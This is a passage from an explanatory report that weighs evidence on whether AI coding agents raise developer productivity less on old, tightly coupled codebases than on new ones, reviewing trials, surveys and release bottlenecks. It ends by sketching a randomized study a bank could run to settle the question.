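Some evidence suggests that the bottleneck can move. Agents that work alone raised pull requests by 72%, more than twice their effect on commits, because they open the requests themselves. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between coding and releases to narrow as AI takes over more stages, but they leave open how far it can take over reviewing and integrating. CircleCI's figures suggest that automated testing has kept up with AI better than the later steps.

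In the JetBrains survey, 48.8% of organisations used AI for at least one task connected with building, testing or releasing software, but only 8% ran AI steps directly within a build or test. They mostly used it outside the automated pipeline, to review code, write or repair tests and find out why a build had failed. Organisations that didn't use it cited low priority, privacy, cost and satisfaction with their existing setup. Pogorelec doesn't report how accurate the AI reviews were or how much time they saved.

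AI reviewers would probably help most with small, routine changes that have good tests, like the maintenance changes that Spotify mostly merges without human review. They could check the insurer's portal for security flaws or find a missing test within minutes of each change. But the insurer would still need a person to review changes that depend on unwritten rules, such as the one about the first digit of a policy number.

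Faster review also can't shorten a wait set by the release schedule. The first row of the table below shows how the insurer's 30 days might divide up. The release wait is ten working days because a change that is ready at a random point in the month waits half a month on average for the next release weekend. With weekly releases, the average wait would be two and a half working days.

| Scenario | Analysis | Coding | Review | Testing | Release wait | Total days |
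|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 30 |
| Instant coding | 5 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 27 |
| Weekly releases, no AI | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Instant coding, with review and testing four times as fast | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| Instant coding, faster review and testing, and weekly releases | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

Weekly releases alone would save more than twice as much time as instant coding. Using AI for review and testing would save more still, and combining all these changes would cut the total time by almost two-thirds. The insurer's managers could approve weekly releases without buying any AI tool, but they would first need tests and a rollback procedure they trusted enough to use every week.

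The two-day figure for testing is the most doubtful number in the table. Agents could test the customer portal that quickly. But the insurer might want to run a new version of the batch job beside the old one through a month-end before trusting it, and faster agents wouldn't shorten that wait.

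## Measured gains in new and in old codebases

To show that coding agents help less on old software, a study has to compare people working with and without AI, then check whether the difference is smaller on old code than on new. Researchers can randomly assign who gets AI, or which tasks they may use it for, but they can't randomly assign a system's age. Old systems also tend to differ from new ones in language, tests and staff, and any of these could explain a smaller gain. Most published studies compare people working with and without AI but don't compare the gains on new and old code.

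### Early trials

In an early experiment, Peng and colleagues asked developers to write a JavaScript web server from scratch, and GitHub Copilot raised their productivity by 55.8%, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

Cui, Demirer and colleagues then ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to Copilot, which was mainly an autocomplete tool at the time, completed 26% more tasks. The gain was concentrated among junior developers, and Vilas Boas and colleagues report that senior developers who knew their codebase sped up little or not at all. The 26% figure is now mostly of historical interest because autocomplete does much less than a current agent. It is also an average across whatever code the developers were working on.

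*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran on large, mature open-source projects. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, in projects they regularly worked on. For each task, METR allowed or prohibited AI at random, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

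Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%.

Developers in Becker and colleagues' trial took 19% more time per task, which means about 16% fewer tasks per hour (1 / 1.19 ≈ 0.84), while Cui and colleagues found a 26% increase in completed tasks. The two trials used different tools, people, code and measures. Becker and colleagues timed tasks that the developers had defined in advance, because a count of completed tasks can rise when people just split their work into smaller pieces.

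The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, so the result fits the idea that AI helps less on mature systems. But the trial included only mature projects, with no new codebases for comparison. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer for the other nine.

These projects also differ from the insurer's batch job because they had active maintainers and strict reviews, and their developers had worked on them for five years on average. An agent can't save much reading time for someone who already knows the code. At the insurer, where few people understand the batch job, it might save a lot more, but its mistakes would also be harder to spot.

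### The follow-up trial

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, who completed more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first experiment.

| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI (%) | Confidence interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19 | +2 to +39 |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18 | −38 to +9 |
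| Follow-up, new recruits | 47 | −4 | −15 to +9 |

Both groups in the follow-up worked faster with AI on average, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR doesn't trust these averages much, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they chose. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

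Of the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the others, an average of 35%. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Others found it hard to record their hours because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much it has grown since early 2025.

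METR recruited the new developers from a more diverse set of projects, including smaller, less mature and more greenfield ones. Their measured gain was smaller than that of the returning developers, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that AI helps more on new code. If the intervals in the table are 95% intervals, the difference between the two groups is about one standard error. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time even if AI helped both groups equally.

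The groups differed in more than project age. The returning developers had already taken part in a trial with AI tools and were the ones willing to come back for a third of the pay. To isolate the effect of project age, METR would have to compare similar developers on new and old projects.

The estimate moved from 19% slower for the original 16 developers to 18% faster for the ten who returned. By the same rough calculation, a shift that large would be unlikely by chance. If the returning developers stayed on the same kind of project, this gives some support to the temporary-gap view. But the six who didn't return may have been the ones who benefited least.

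TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the follow-up data and found a 6% speedup overall. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped the missing ones about as much as those it helped most in the sample. TFD presents this as a rough exercise that deliberately leans towards a large speedup.

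### Old and new repositories at one company

The most direct comparison of old and new code comes from a company that had told its engineers to double their output. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells business software, and its code includes a core written in Ruby since 2012 and newer services in TypeScript, Python and Go. The developers first used Cursor and later Claude Code.

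The company didn't choose at random who used AI. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that person started using it, with colleagues who never did so as a guide to the general trend. Their basic model is:

log(y) = α + β₁ × Adopted + β₂ × Post + ε

Here *y* is the number of pull requests a developer opened in a month, and α is that developer's usual level. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise. Post is 1 after the company announced its target in June 2025, and ε is random variation. β₁ is the effect of using AI, which multiplies pull requests by e^β₁ because the model uses logarithms.

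| Repositories | β₁ | Change in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Created since 2022 | 0.364 | +44% |
| Created before 2022 | 0.117 | +12%, not statistically significant |

The difference between the two groups is itself statistically significant (p < 0.01). This needed its own test because a significant result and an insignificant one may not differ significantly from each other. He and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with the slowdown METR first measured on mature projects.

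Both percentages are probably too high. Without the split by age, the same model gives a gain of 42%. That falls to about 22% when He and colleagues compare developers only with coworkers in the same month, and to about 14% when they compare AI adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted it.

The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so He and colleagues can't fully separate the age of the code from its language and tools. Developers may also have changed which repositories they worked in. The company grew from about 500 repositories to more than 1,000 during the study. If a developer who spent half the week on the Ruby core gets Claude Code and moves to a new service, pull requests will rise in the newer group and fall in the older one, even if that developer works no faster.

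The code counted as "old" here is also much newer than the insurer's. A repository from 2021 counts as old, and the Ruby core was only about 14 years old when the study ended. The company paid for unlimited AI use and encouraged experiments, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit rather than a typical result.

The share of changes that developers reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it wouldn't reveal a wrong premium that nobody had noticed. *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports less reassuring data from 22,000 developers at customers of Faros AI, a software-analytics company. By May 2026, individual gains had lasted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than the gains.

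The study found little evidence that each new model widens the gains. Developers who used AI did not increase their lead over non-users after any of three model releases, including Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. But that comparison is imprecise because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. It also would not show improvements that reached both groups at once, such as better automated review.

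### Current agents at Microsoft

In early 2026, Microsoft offered its engineers two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers over about four months and estimated that those who adopted either tool merged roughly 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have.

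Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding a new kind of agent, not from using AI for the first time. The engineers also chose whether to adopt it. Murphy-Hill and colleagues asked which engineers benefited most, but not which code those engineers were working on. The study shows that agents can raise output at a large company with plenty of existing software, but not how the gain divides between old and new systems.

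Randomized experiments inside companies have also had inconsistent results. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite earlier field experiments whose results ranged from no significant change in merged pull requests to a significant increase.

### The Stanford figures

Yegor Denisov-Blanch of Stanford University, one of He's co-authors, found the widest gap in gains between new and old code. The software consultancy INNOQ published the figures from one of his talks.

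| Productivity gain | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New projects (greenfield) | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Existing projects (brownfield) | 15–20% | 0–10% |

The two extremes that people often quote alone, 35–40% and 0–10%, differ in both the difficulty of the task and the age of the code. Using the middle of each range, the gain on simple tasks is 20 percentage points lower in existing projects than in new ones. Within new projects, the gain is 25 points lower on complex tasks than on simple ones. By these figures, a task's difficulty matters at least as much as the age of the code.

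If 80% of the work on a new system were simple, but only 20% of the work on an old one, the average gains would be 32.5% on the new system and 7.5% on the old one. If half the work on each system were simple, the gains would be 25% and about 11%, and the gap would shrink from 25 percentage points to about 14.

Gains also varied with the popularity of the programming language. For popular languages, they were 20–25% on simple tasks and 10–15% on complex ones. For rare languages, they were 0–5% on simple tasks, and productivity fell by as much as 5% on complex ones. INNOQ gives COBOL as an example of a rare language, although the newest models are reportedly much better at it.

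The basis for these percentages is unclear. A summary hosted by CAST, which sells software analysis tools, describes millions of commits from more than 100,000 engineers. INNOQ describes a survey of 136 teams in 27 countries and treats the percentages as self-reported gains. The two accounts may refer to different parts of the research. Neither gives the dates of the data or names the AI tools, so readers can't tell whether the figures describe autocomplete or agents. For now, the percentages are weaker evidence than He and colleagues' comparison, even though their total sample may be much larger.

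*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a gap. It argues that most studies reporting gains rely on greenfield tasks, while developers on established systems have to check each AI suggestion against existing conventions and tests. It cites an estimate that this check takes senior developers 4.3 minutes per suggestion and juniors 1.2 minutes. If a suggestion saves a senior developer three minutes of typing, checking it takes more time than it saves. The paper also calls checking the main cause of the slowdown METR measured, which is too strong because Becker and colleagues found evidence for five separate causes.

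### Experiments on unfamiliar old code

METR's first trial tested people who knew their projects well. Two other experiments more closely resemble the situation of someone who has just inherited an old system.

In *AI-Assisted Coding for Software Modernisation*, Belcher describes an event in Manchester run by Codurance, which sells modernisation services. Participants worked in pairs on two codebases that resembled legacy systems. The code was tightly coupled and contained planted faults, and tests covered less than 5% of it. The pairs had two and a half hours on each codebase to add tests, fix faults and build new features.

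Codurance used a crossover design. One group worked with AI in the morning and without it in the afternoon, and the other did the reverse. Everyone therefore worked both ways, and afternoon tiredness affected both conditions. The design can't remove every bias, because a pair that learned something useful from an agent in the morning could still apply that knowledge when working without AI in the afternoon.

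Participants found that AI helped them understand the code and write missing tests quickly. One group let the AI take over completely and then struggled to explain how the parts fitted together. These are participants' impressions, and Belcher gives no measured times or fault counts. Codurance plans to publish a detailed comparison of the finished code, but it will compare work done with and without AI only on old code.

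*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports an experiment in which people changed existing code with and without Copilot. They performed better with Copilot, but they didn't reliably understand the code any better. They could describe the behaviour they wanted, ask Copilot to find and change the relevant code, and run the tests. That approach might work well on the insurer's customer portal, where good tests would catch most mistakes. On the batch job, a developer who finished quickly without learning how the code works would struggle to notice a lost rule.

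### What surveys add

Surveys reach many more companies than trials do, but they rely on people's estimates of their own productivity. The developers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had made them 19% slower, so a survey of the same people would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

BCG's *State of GenAI across SDLC* (2025), a November 2025 survey of about 500 technology executives, is one of the few surveys that separates companies by the structure of their software. About 15% of companies with service-oriented or cloud-native code reported productivity gains above 30%, compared with 8% of those with more monolithic systems, in which one large program handles most functions.

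BCG concludes that old technology doesn't prevent large gains. That's fair, since some companies with monolithic systems reported large gains, but these companies were only about half as likely to do so. Company size could explain much of this difference. Large gains were also about half as common at companies with revenues above $10 billion (8%) as at those with $25 million to $100 million (15%), and big companies may well have more monolithic software. Fewer than 10% of the organisations had deployed an AI tool specifically for legacy code.

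Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking development work, surveyed more than 1,100 professionals and about 400 managers for its 2026 report. According to Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), 87% of the professionals said AI helped them write and deliver code faster. But the share of developers who said it saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 25% in a year.

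A fall that steep is questionable because the tools improved over the same period. The 68% comes from Atlassian's *developer experience report 2025* (2025), which surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries. The two surveys may have sampled quite different people. Developers' baseline may also have changed, since someone who has used an agent every day for a year may no longer remember how long the work took without one.

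Inside IT also reports that 72% agreed development had more friction than before AI. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports instead that only 28% had noticeably less friction. The two numbers add up to 100%, so the 72% may include everyone who noticed no change.

In the same survey, 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing AI-generated code. Developers also said they were slowed down by searching for information (51%), meetings (50%) and technical debt (44%). Those working on old systems probably have more trouble with reviewing AI-generated code and searching for information, but the published figures don't separate them from developers on new systems.

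The survey described earlier, which the research firm Coleman Parkes ran for Undo, covered only companies with complex software. According to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026), it found that coding agents have shifted the main bottleneck to debugging, understanding code and maintenance. The survey has no figures from before these companies used AI, or from companies with simpler software, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from AI and how much from complexity.

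### A study that would settle the question

A large bank with 200 software systems could run a much better test by giving a current agent to the teams behind 100 randomly chosen systems while the other teams keep their existing tools. After a year, everyone would get the agent. The bank would have to introduce it gradually anyway, so choosing the order at random would add little work. The comparison by He and colleagues would have been an experiment if the company they studied had done this.

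The bank should choose whole teams rather than individual tasks or developers. Choosing by task would make people do some of their work without AI, and METR's follow-up shows the problems that can cause. If the bank chose individual developers, the agent would probably spread to their colleagues. At Microsoft, an engineer's odds of trying Copilot CLI were more than three times as high when over a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it. Letting the comparison teams keep their existing tools would also give them less reason to use the new agent secretly.

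The bank would grade each system by age and coupling before assigning the agent. Most studies mix the two. The insurer's systems show why they are different:

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| New | A website that gives price estimates | The billing service, which depends on the nightly extract |
| Old | A 1990s program that prints address labels | The nightly batch job |

If agents save little time on the billing service and the batch job but a lot on the label program, coupling is the more likely cause. If they save little on both old programs and a lot on both new ones, the more likely cause is age or something that comes with it, such as language or missing documentation. The bank would assign the agent separately within each of the four groups and record each task's language, test coverage and difficulty. The Stanford figures suggest that a difference in difficulty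 could otherwise look like an effect of age.

A second random choice could help identify the cause. Before the study starts, the bank could randomly pick half of its old systems, write tests for them and interview the people who know their unwritten rules. If agents then help much more on those systems than on the other half, missing knowledge and tests were holding them back. If they don't, the cause is something else, perhaps the programming language or the release process.

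The bank would measure the time from request to release, because Demirer and colleagues found that large increases in commits led to much smaller increases in releases. It would also count failures and repairs for at least a year afterwards, since DORA links heavier AI use with less stable delivery. A year would cover every quarter-end and give staff time to notice losses that are easy to miss, like the missing approval email in the Visual Basic rewrite. The cost of each change should include the hours spent on review and repair.

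The study would need a lot of work to measure. Finding out whether AI helps more on new code than on old takes about four times as many tasks as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Each half of the data gives a less precise estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other adds their errors together. METR's first trial had 246 tasks and a standard error of about 0.079 on a logarithmic scale. With *N* tasks split evenly between old and new code and equally variable times, the standard error of the difference would be about:

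2 × 0.079 × √(246 / N)

Suppose agents cut task times by 30% on new code and 10% on old code. The bank would need about 760 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the savings were 20% and 10%, it would need about 3,500. Assigning whole teams would raise both numbers, because tasks done by one team tend to resemble each other. A bank with 200 systems could still complete enough tasks within a year, but the insurer, with one mainframe and three services, could not.

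The agent would probably also change during the study. The 28 months covered by He and colleagues included three major model releases, and a bank that kept an old model for a year would be measuring a product no longer on sale. It could instead update the agent as new models came out, add newly chosen teams each quarter, and compare the quarters. That would show whether the gap between new and old code was closing, but it would need several times as many tasks.
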